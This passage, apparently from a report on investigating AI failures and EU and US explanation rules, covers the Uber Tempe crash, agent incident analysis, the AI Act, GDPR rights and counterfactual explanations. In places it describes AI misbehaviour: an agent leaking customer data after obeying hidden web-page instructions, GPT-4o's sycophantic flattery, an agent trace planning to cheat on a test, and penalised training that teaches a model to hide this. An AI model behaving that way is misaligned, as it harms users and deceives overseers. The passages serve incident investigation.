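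Investigators also used the records to check the operator's account. She told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet had no record of any interaction at that time. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes. The driving system's data could not have shown what she was doing, which is why EASA wants recordings of the user as well as the system.

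### Which factors caused the crash?

Investigators need the causes of one particular event, which philosophers call *actual causes*. That distraction makes crashes more likely is a general claim. Whether distraction caused this crash is a claim about a single night. The usual test is to ask whether the harm would have occurred without the factor. In Tempe, several factors appear to pass:

| If this had been different | What the evidence suggests |
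|---|---|
| The operator had been watching the road | She would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force |
| Uber had left Volvo's emergency braking switched on | In Volvo's simulation, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three |
| The car had run Uber's software from six months later | In Uber's simulation, the car braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her |

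This evidence has limits because Volvo and Uber each simulated their own product, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber's newer software contained several changes, including one that kept an object's past positions when its label changed, so the simulation doesn't show which change prevented the crash.

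The test can also miss a cause when two factors were each enough to produce the outcome. Uber had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to avoid needless emergency stops after false alarms. A second rule prevented hard braking altogether if the permitted braking could no longer avoid the collision. The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within those limits.

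If Uber had removed only the delay, the second rule would still have stopped the car from braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. If Uber had removed only the second rule, the delay would have lasted until 0.2 seconds before impact, when braking could achieve almost nothing. The simple test therefore wrongly implies that neither rule caused the car's failure to brake hard.

Investigators can solve this by testing the delay and the second rule separately, each with the other removed. Each then makes a difference, so both count as causes. Fixing only one would have changed very little, and Uber eventually removed both.

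This method can also go wrong if one factor acted first. Suppose a bank's fixed rule closes an alert at 9:00, and the bank's model would have closed the same alert at 9:05. With the rule removed, the model's score appears to be a cause, even though the rule closed the alert before the model ran. An investigator can see this only if the bank recorded when each step took place.

Even a sound test for causes doesn't rank them. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing, possibly influenced by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Separating "probable" from "contributing" causes involves judgement, because either an attentive operator or an active Volvo braking system could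 probably have prevented the death. Anyone who reads only the probable cause may blame one distracted employee, but the NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to regulators, state authorities and Uber.

### Why did the company let it happen?

Investigators examined staffing decisions, training, policies and earlier incidents to learn why so much depended on one person's attention, because the reason could not be found in the car's data.

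About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The second person had made notes about the system's behaviour and could have noticed a hazard. Uber said a new tablet made the notes easy enough for one operator to do both jobs, and the change let it put more cars on the road. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Together, these decisions left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

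Uber also had warning signs. Its training prepared operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they encountered them routinely, but its software did not account for people crossing there. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Its camera recordings could have shown how common the problem was, but supervisors rarely watched them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

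Uber had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads, so the NTSB attributed the weak supervision to an inadequate safety culture. This claim is broader than one about a line of code and harder to test by simulation, but several independent facts support it, including the unused cameras and a drug-testing policy that Uber applied only sporadically.

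By law, the NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame, and courts cannot use its reports in civil claims for damages. A victim's lawyer may need the same records to answer a different question, such as whether the company breached a duty.

### Investigating an AI agent

A car's surroundings are at least partly visible in video. An AI agent acts through websites, files and other software, which may change before anyone investigates. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, and sort the causes of agent incidents into three categories:

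- *System factors* come from development and stay the same across uses, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, makes decisions or acts.

Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a customer's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, weak filtering of inputs is a system factor, and treating the page's text as a command is a cognitive error. The categories point to different remedies, since the user's company can block the page while the developer improves the filter. However, there is no separate category for poor supervision by the organisation using the agent. One of the aviation schemes that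 Ezell and colleagues cite treats unsafe supervision as a separate level, and an investigator should do the same.

To test these possibilities, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Suppose a shop's customer service agent normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice, but gives generic advice when the order database temporarily refuses its requests. The model would seem to be at fault if investigators had only the conversation, so they would also need a record of the database's replies to find the cause. Public incident databases usually lack such details because reporting is voluntary and the data may be private.

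*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that reports on security incidents should also describe how an agent affected the operating system and how people delegated authority to the agent. If an agent faithfully carried out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user, investigators would be wrong to look for a fault in the model. Hidden instructions can also lead an agent to misuse a tool that works correctly. Investigators therefore need to know whose instruction the agent was following as well as which command it ran.

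### What developers have told the public

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The software developer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin" but was much happier with a second one, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

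The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the company's decisions unusually well. OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their doubts. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

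OpenAI was much less certain about why the model changed. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an "early assessment" and said that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

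The account contains no experiment that separates these effects. OpenAI would have had to train eight versions of the model to test three changes in every combination, including one version with none of the changes. OpenAI also did not publish sample conversations, a measurement of how sycophantic the model became, or an estimate of how many people it affected. Outsiders can therefore learn from the failed release decision but can't check the technical explanation.

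xAI's explanation of a failure in May 2025 was stronger on the immediate cause. Its chatbot Grok had started to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. As Ezell and colleagues report, xAI attributed this to a change in the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone with access to the model can test such a claim in minutes by running the same conversations with and without the instruction. To understand the organisation's part in the failure, an investigator would also have to find out who made the change, why, and which check should have caught it.

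### Replaying the event and questioning the model

An investigator may try to reproduce a failure by giving the model the same request. If the failure doesn't recur, that proves little, because a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random. If a harmful answer appears in 2 per cent of runs, there is a 36 per cent chance that it won't appear in any of 50 replays.

The model may also have changed. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on a Thursday, changed its system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. A conversation from that week could have come from the old model, the updated one, or the updated one with new instructions. An investigator who has only the name "GPT-4o" and the text of the conversation may therefore replay it with the wrong configuration.

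Even the right model may respond differently in a different context. In its paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality and model updates. For an agent, the context includes web pages, files, stored memories and tool outputs. If the page with the hidden instructions has disappeared, the investigator needs a stored copy of what the agent read.

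Replays are more useful as an experiment in which only one factor changes. Suppose investigators run the agent 200 times with the hidden instructions and 200 times without them. (The figures are invented.) It leaks the data in 60 runs with the instructions and in 20 without. The instructions raised the chance of a leak from 10 to 30 per cent, but some leaks would have occurred anyway. For a leak that occurred with the instructions present, the chance that it would not have occurred without them is at least:

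(0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30 ≈ 0.67

So if the replays match the original conditions, and ignoring chance variation in the counts, the instructions were probably a cause of the original leak. The evidence would be much stronger if the agent had leaked nothing in the 200 runs without the instructions.

A model's own account of why it acted as it did is weak evidence. The model produces that account as new text, from the conversation and whatever records it receives, rather than looking up a stored record of the computation behind the original output. If the developer has updated the model since that output, a different model may be answering. The question can also suggest an answer, as in "Did the web page confuse you?"

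The reasoning trace from the original run is better evidence, despite its omissions. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose trace contained an explicit plan to cheat on a test by skipping parts of it. They also cite a finding that strongly penalising such thoughts in training can teach a model to hide the behaviour. An investigator needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its traces, because a trace with no sign of cheating is weaker evidence if training penalised such signs.

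The NTSB's treatment of the operator is a good example to follow. Investigators took down her account, compared it with the tablet, the video and the phone records, and relied on that evidence where her account differed. A model's account of its own behaviour can likewise suggest what to look for, but it needs support from records that the model did not write.

### When a complete log is not enough

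A log can list every action and still lack the information an investigator needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives the example of two AI agents in one company. The first is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned takeover, and the second is allowed to send messages to the company's traders. The log shows that the first agent read a document and that the second then sent a message, both with permission. The company has broken the rules only if information from the document reached the message, which the log does not show.

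The log would look the same whether or not that happened, so no method of analysing it could tell the two cases apart, and protecting it from alteration would not help. Janssen puts this more generally. Let D be a yes-or-no finding about particular events, and E the recorded evidence. E is enough to determine D only if some procedure *f*(E) gives the correct answer in every case the question covers.

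From this, Janssen derives a criterion for an adequate record. It must contain a *typing*, which assigns the recorded events to the categories that matter legally, such as "protected data". It must also contain the *relation* on which the answer depends, such as whether one item came from another or whether a permission was valid at the time. Janssen applies the criterion to four questions:

| Question | What a bare log shows | What the record must add |
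|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The agent sent something | The type of data, and whether the destination was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action went ahead | Who had the authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did the barrier between the two agents hold? | One agent read a file and the other sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file, and which side of the barrier each was on |
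| Was the agent's authority valid when it used it? | The agent used a permission | Who granted it, what it covered, and whether it had expired or been withdrawn |

Janssen claims only that these additions are necessary. A record may contain them and still be incomplete or false, for example if someone labelled confidential data as public. Some links are also hard to record, such as when a person reads a figure on one screen and types it into another. The criterion doesn't cover broader questions such as whether a system is fair or explainable, so a record can meet it without showing why a model produced an output.

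The argument is sound but partly true by definition, because Janssen defines a "bare log" as one that lacks the necessary information. It does not show how often real logs lack that information. Janssen plans to give three groups of experts the same cases with different records. The first group would get a bare log, the second a log that also shows how items derive from one another, and the third a record that contains both typing and relations. If the first group did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be wrong or trivial in practice. Janssen had no results when the paper appeared in July 2026.

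Investigators can sometimes use other evidence to work out what a log doesn't show. The log of the car in Tempe did not show whether the operator could have intervened in time. The NTSB worked this out from the shape of the road, a test of how far ahead a driver could see, and measurements of the car's braking, because the road and the car were still there to examine. An agent's permissions may leave no comparable evidence. If a company overwrites its list of permissions whenever it changes one, an investigator may be unable to establish whether the agent had authority to send a file at 14:05 on the day of the incident, even if the log shows in detail that it did send it.

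## What does the law require to be explained, to whom and when?

Investigators can use only the records that someone kept, and EU law increasingly determines who must keep them. Most of the duties in the AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply to *high-risk* systems. These are either systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, or stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in fields such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services.

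Many AI systems belong to neither group. The bank's money-laundering model is probably not high-risk, because Annex III lists credit scoring but not money-laundering detection. A model that scores the bank's loan applicants is high-risk, so it is a better example of what the Act requires.

### Who explains what under the AI Act

The EU changed the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Its main duties of explanation follow the stages of a system's life:

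| Stage and article | Who informs whom | About what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release (11) | Provider informs authorities and certification bodies | How the system meets the Act's requirements | Before release, with later updates |
| Operation (12) | System records events for provider, deployer and authorities | Signs of risk or major change, and data for monitoring | Automatically, throughout its life |
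| Handover (13) | Provider informs deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limits, known risks, how to interpret outputs | With the system |
| Operation (14) | Provider equips the people who oversee the system | What it can and can't do, how to interpret, override and stop it | While it is in use |
| Operation (26) | Deployer informs workers and affected persons | That it uses the system | Workers before use; no set moment for others |
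| Operation (26) | Deployer informs provider and authorities | Risks and serious incidents | Risks without undue delay, incidents immediately |
| Monitoring (72) | Provider collects data from deployers and other sources | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout its life |
| Serious incident (73) | Provider informs the national authority | The incident, then the results of an investigation | As soon as a causal link is likely, and within 15 days |
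| Later challenge (86) | Deployer informs the affected person | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | After the decision, with no set deadline |

Under Article 13, the instructions given to a bank that buys a loan model must state how accurate the model was in testing and what could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups. The bank could then learn, for example, that the model underrates self-employed applicants.

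Under Article 14, the bank's loan officers must be able to understand the model's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The bank must choose people with the competence, training and authority to do this, and support them. The Act leaves the form of oversight largely open, but for remote biometric identification it generally requires a gate, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The log must identify both people. Police and border authorities can be exempt.

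The deadline for reporting an incident drops to ten days after a death, and to two days after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A thorough investigation takes longer than that, so the Act allows an incomplete first report. To protect the evidence, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. For medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. A death caused by the hospital's CT tool would therefore be reported under the device rules.

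Under the record-keeping rules, global explanations may remain possible for longer than local ones. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, while providers and deployers must keep logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep their logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period. If an applicant asks about a refusal after eight months, the documentation will still describe how the model works, but the record of the applicant's case may be gone. Article 12 does not include answering affected people among the purposes for which it requires logs. A careful deployer will therefore keep the inputs and output behind each refusal for as long as somebody can challenge it, if data-protection law allows.

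Regulators can demand more than anyone else. National authorities get full access to the documentation and the training and testing data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to explain their systems. This power covers many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms.

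### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 11 to 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

Older systems can stay outside the Act for much longer. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A bank that installs a loan model in November 2027 and never significantly changes it could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

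It is unclear whether Articles 72, 73 and 86 already apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the Act became generally applicable, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page written before the amendment, gives the same date for the right to an explanation. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and these three articles are in Chapter IX, so formally they already apply. But they concern high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The exemption for older systems also covers deployers, who owe the explanation under Article 86. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably face both objections.

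The Commission is also late in issuing guidance. It was supposed to explain the incident-reporting duty by August 2025 but had published only a draft by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Commission's guidance on monitoring after release is due by 2 September 2027.

For some products, other laws will impose the duties. Aviation has its own rules, and the European Union has now taken the same approach to machinery. The Commission must write requirements for AI in machinery that reflect Articles 11 to 14, 72 and 73 and apply by 2 August 2028. The instructions to the Commission do not mention the deployer's duties in Article 26.

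### Does the person who decides get a local explanation?

In their 2023 report for CERRE, Maxwell and Dumas found that the draft Act's documentation and user notices explained the system as a whole, and that the Act contained no specific requirement to explain individual outputs. They considered such local explanations essential for effective oversight, safety and fundamental rights.

The final text addresses this criticism for the affected person but only partly for the person making the decision. Article 86 provides a local explanation, but only after the decision. A loan officer who is still deciding whether to accept or reject a score has to rely on Articles 13 and 14.

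Under Article 13, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, "where applicable". A provider must therefore describe any explanation feature the system has, but is not clearly required to build one. Article 14 goes further by requiring that the officer be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools. If the officer cannot interpret a score without reasons, a court could read this requirement as a duty to supply them. A provider could reply that a score of 46 is already interpretable if the bank knows the scale's error rates.

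The lack of a firm duty is less of a loss than it may seem, because in experiments local explanations that people can't check have often failed to improve their decisions. A blanket requirement could fill screens with unhelpful charts. Maxwell and Dumas, who did not ask for such a requirement, wanted providers to consider local explanations when they assess risks, deployers to adapt them, and the Commission to write guidelines on when they are necessary and what makes them meaningful.

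That last request could still succeed, because the Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but Article 86 is not a required topic. The Commission could therefore explain in detail what a bank needs to know about its loan model without explaining what the bank must tell an applicant.

### The affected person's two rights

An affected person may already have a stronger right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. The organisation responsible for the data normally has a month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. It must also provide this information when it obtains the data, before any decision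 is made. In most cases where the GDPR allows such decisions, the person can also demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

The EU Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and a federal court agreed that the agency had not done so adequately. The City of Vienna refused the woman's request to enforce the court's decision, on the ground that the agency had already given her enough information. She appealed, and the Vienna court asked the EU court what information she was entitled to.

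The EU court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The agency must do this even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

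The court also ruled that if a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

This requires an explanation to be faithful as well as clear. An agency that gives a plausible reason its model did not use has not explained the procedure it "actually applied". A post-hoc method that only approximates the model could therefore fail to meet the requirement, though the court did not discuss particular techniques.

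Whether the GDPR right applies depends partly on what the human does. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other evidence, the decision is not solely automated. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The applicant may then have a claim against the agency even though a person at the lender signed the refusal.

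Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR right does not. In the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It covers the stand-alone uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient whose bleed the CT tool missed would have to rely on other law.

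Suppose a bank requires a score of 50 and refuses an applicant who scores 46. It could write: "We used an automated credit score. Yours was below our minimum, and our loan officer found no reason to make an exception." This explains the system's role and perhaps the formal ground for the decision, but not why the score was low. It is an open question whether the score counts as one of the "main elements" that the bank must explain. If it does, the bank needs reasons that perhaps only the model's provider can supply, and the instructions for deployers may not contain them.

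### "With 200 euros more income, you would have been accepted"

The court's suggestion about different data resembles a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues. The method is attractive because an applicant can understand the explanation without knowing how the model works.

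Say the bank calculates its score like this:

score = monthly income in euros / 50 + 2 × years in current job − 10 × missed payments − 5 if the applicant lives in a certain district

The applicant earns 2,550 euros, has been in the same job for five years, has one missed payment on record and lives in that district. The score is 51 + 10 − 10 − 5 = 46. Each of the following changes would have been enough:

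| Change | New score | What the applicant might do |
|---|---|---|
| 200 euros more income | 50 | Earn more and apply again |
| Two more years in the job | 50 | Wait |
| No missed payment on record | 56 | Check the record and have any error corrected |
| An address in another district | 51 | Challenge the rule as unfair |

All four explanations are true, and a bank that has to send only one can choose which. The first makes a modest income look like the reason for the refusal. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, an applicant who receives only the first explanation may spend a year trying to earn more instead of correcting the record. An explanation meant to help people contest a decision should therefore include the data that could be wrong and the rules that could be unfair, even if the applicant can't change them, while one meant to help them succeed next time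 should concentrate on what they can change.

The fourth row shows why a cause of a decision need not be a valid reason for it. The address was a cause because it made a difference to the outcome. A valid reason must be able to justify the refusal, and which side of a street this person lives on may have no bearing on whether they will repay. If most of the district's residents belong to one ethnic group, the rule may also be unlawful discrimination. The bank still has to justify using the address after the counterfactual has identified it as a cause.

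A valid reason for a refusal is also not always a cause of it. Existing debts might justify a refusal, but this bank's formula doesn't include them, so the applicant could pay off every debt and still score 46. Applicants need to know the causes to find out what happened, and the bank's justification to judge whether it was acceptable. A list of influential features provides at most the causes.

Even a true and relevant counterfactual can be bad advice. The original explanation holds only if nothing else changes. If the applicant earns 200 euros more by changing jobs, the years in the current job fall to zero and the score drops to 55 + 0 − 10 − 5 = 40. With a new job, the applicant would need an income of 3,250 euros, 700 more than now.

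### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose *explanation cards* to make such assumptions visible. A card supplements an ordinary explanation with information about how far it holds and plain instructions on what the reader can and can't conclude from it. The provider, who has access to the model, has to supply both so that the reader doesn't have to guess.

Their own example is an applicant aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. This plan takes for granted that the model behaves sensibly in ways that can be stated precisely. Let *f*(*x*) be the score of an applicant with data *x*, and *t* the minimum for acceptance:

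- *Monotonicity*: if the applicant goes beyond the suggested change, for example by saving even more, *f*(*x*) stays at or above *t*.
- *Stability of the counterfactual*: *f*(*x*) is at or above *t* for everyone within a certain range around the suggested profile, so being two years older does no harm.
- *Stability around the input*: people within a certain range of the applicant's present profile are also refused now, and would be accepted after the same change.

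A complicated model can violate all of these. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives reliable information about how the model behaves if and only if it has either kind of stability. That information may still be useless in practice if the range is tiny, so the card includes the range.

They built a card for a simple model trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks, and states that any larger amount also works as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. It warns that changing jobs or having a different number of dependants may alter the result. It also states that similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account get the same refusal and advice. The applicant learns how to reapply, and can also see that age and a checking account may affect the model's decision, which could be a reason to ask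 whether they should.

For the invented bank, a card might read: "With 200 euros more income, you would be accepted. This also holds if you earn even more, but not if you miss another payment or change or lose your job." Adding just the second sentence to the counterfactual would have prevented the applicant's mistake.

Cards for professionals are harder to write. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor uses SHAP, which gives each feature's contribution to a prediction, to understand a model that predicts heart disease. The contributions of age are higher for older patients, so the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. The opposite can be true, because a change in age can also alter the contributions of other features. With invented figures:

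| Age | Contribution of age | Contribution of chest pain during exercise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 53 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Age contributes more at 53, but the prediction is lower. The doctor's reading is safe only if the model is *additive*, meaning that it adds up separate effects that each depend on only one feature. Few complex models are additive overall, but some come close for a group of similar patients. The card therefore shows how the prediction changes when age is varied for the 50 patients most similar to this one, with one line for the largest change and one for the smallest. If the two lines are close together, the doctor can read the chart in the natural way. If they are far apart, the card warns that the chart does not show how the prediction depends on age.

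Günther and colleagues argue that providers could use cards to meet their duties to deployers under Article 13, and that deployers could use the same cards when preparing explanations under Article 86. This would partly address the problem that the bank must give the explanation while the provider is the one that understands the model. Providers could generate the cards automatically from text templates.

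The researchers leave user studies to future work, so nobody knows yet whether applicants or doctors understand the cards or make fewer mistakes with them. A card also describes only the current model. If the bank replaces that model, an applicant who has followed the card's advice may still be refused unless the bank has promised to honour that advice. A card shows how far an explanation holds, but not whether the rule it describes is fair.

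### The American test for clinical software

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical decision support software depends partly on whether a doctor can review the reasons for its recommendations. In 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies this exclusion.

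The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally use, and it must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

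For this last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, intended patients, logic, underlying data and validation results. The clinician should also see which of the patient's data the software used and whether any were missing. The first is a global explanation and the second a local one, and the clinician has to receive both in time to use them.

Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or a stroke remains a device even if it displays its reasons, because a clinician who has to act at once may not have time to review them. The manufacturer then has to meet the requirements for devices instead of relying on the clinician to catch errors. The hospital's CT tool would also be a device, because it analyses images.

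Before the 2026 revision, the FDA treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation makes the clinician's own review more important, because the screen shows no alternatives to prompt a comparison.

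The two legal systems therefore give companies different incentives. An EU provider of a high-risk system must support interpretation as well as meet the other requirements. An American company can avoid device regulation by making its software's reasons reviewable. This rewards clear explanations but also tempts companies to present software as more reviewable than it is. The FDA's condition concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a company can satisfy it without a trial showing that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. In the hospital experiment with deliberately biased models, most of the harm to clinicians' accuracy remained when they could see the heatmaps.

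The American exclusion also covers only software that advises health professionals, not software that advises patients directly. The guidance gives patients no right to learn why a doctor's software recommended a treatment.

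## Can accuracy and testing take the place of explanations?

European and American rules are both based on the assumption that reasons protect people, whether a bank gives them to an applicant or a doctor reads them on a screen. Several philosophers and medical researchers doubt this. They argue that a well-tested system deserves trust even if nobody can explain a particular output, and that insisting on reasons can harm people if it leads a hospital to choose a less accurate system.

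### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations that were wrong. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from breast cancer patients, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials refuted the theory.

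The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not hold AI to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. As Buijsman (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, if a hospital prefers an explainable system to a more accurate one, patients suffer missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Some authors call this preference a "lethal prejudice", but Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reject that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

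The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk seems to be a counterexample to London's view. A defender of that view can reply that the model correctly predicted who dies given the usual care, which was all its data could show. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. On this view, a hospital should test a system for one specific use and permit no other. That is sound advice, but someone has to notice that the two questions differ, and a visible rule about asthma makes that much easier.

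Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the most developed defence of opaque systems. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable:

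- its results agree with known solutions and experimental data;
- they reflect core features of the model, and not the way its designers simplified reality;
- earlier versions and uses have a record of success or failure;
- experts in the field have examined and approved it.

Durán and Jongsma count transparency as further evidence of reliability, but deny that it is enough. A post-hoc explanation method is itself a program, and a user who can't follow the model usually can't follow the method either, so they end up doubting the method instead of the model. This is a strong objection to a chart that the user must take on trust, but it doesn't apply to an explanation the user can check. For example, a person can trace a path through a maze to check that it works without trusting the program that drew it.

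They also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a system reliably predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction alone doesn't determine which choice is right, so Durán and Jongsma keep the doctor in the loop. The doctor must be able to explain the treatment to the parents but doesn't have to explain the algorithm. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including the gap between a justified belief and a justified action.

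### Explanations for testers but not for doctors

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a narrower objection in 2021. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that they accept explanation methods can help people understand a model in general, but not judge a single output. A heatmap may highlight a kidney without showing whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place, so the doctor has to rely on intuition.

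Ghassemi warned in a 2020 talk that explanations can make doctors trust a system too much. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that she cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when a model's formula was visible than when it was hidden. She wanted doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population in its training data, and wanted auditors to use explanations to find flaws and biases.

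On this view, the need for local explanations depends on the stage. A tester can compare explanations of hundreds of cases, form a suspicion and test it by changing the inputs, whereas a doctor with one patient has one explanation and little to compare it with. *Clinical deployment environments* similarly accepts that current explanation methods can't establish whether a recommendation is correct, but recommends them for developers' troubleshooting, service providers' risk management and auditors' checks. Ghassemi's proposal still gives the doctor a global explanation of where the model tends to fail.

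Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection fits images much better than patient records, because a glucose level means something by itself, unlike a single pixel. A doctor who learns that a warning rests mainly on glucose can check whether the value is recent. Doctors can also report strange reasons they notice in single cases, which can help whoever monitors the model find a wider fault. This is plausible, but Cinà and colleagues support it with an account of how doctors work, not with trials showing that doctors catch more errors with explanations.

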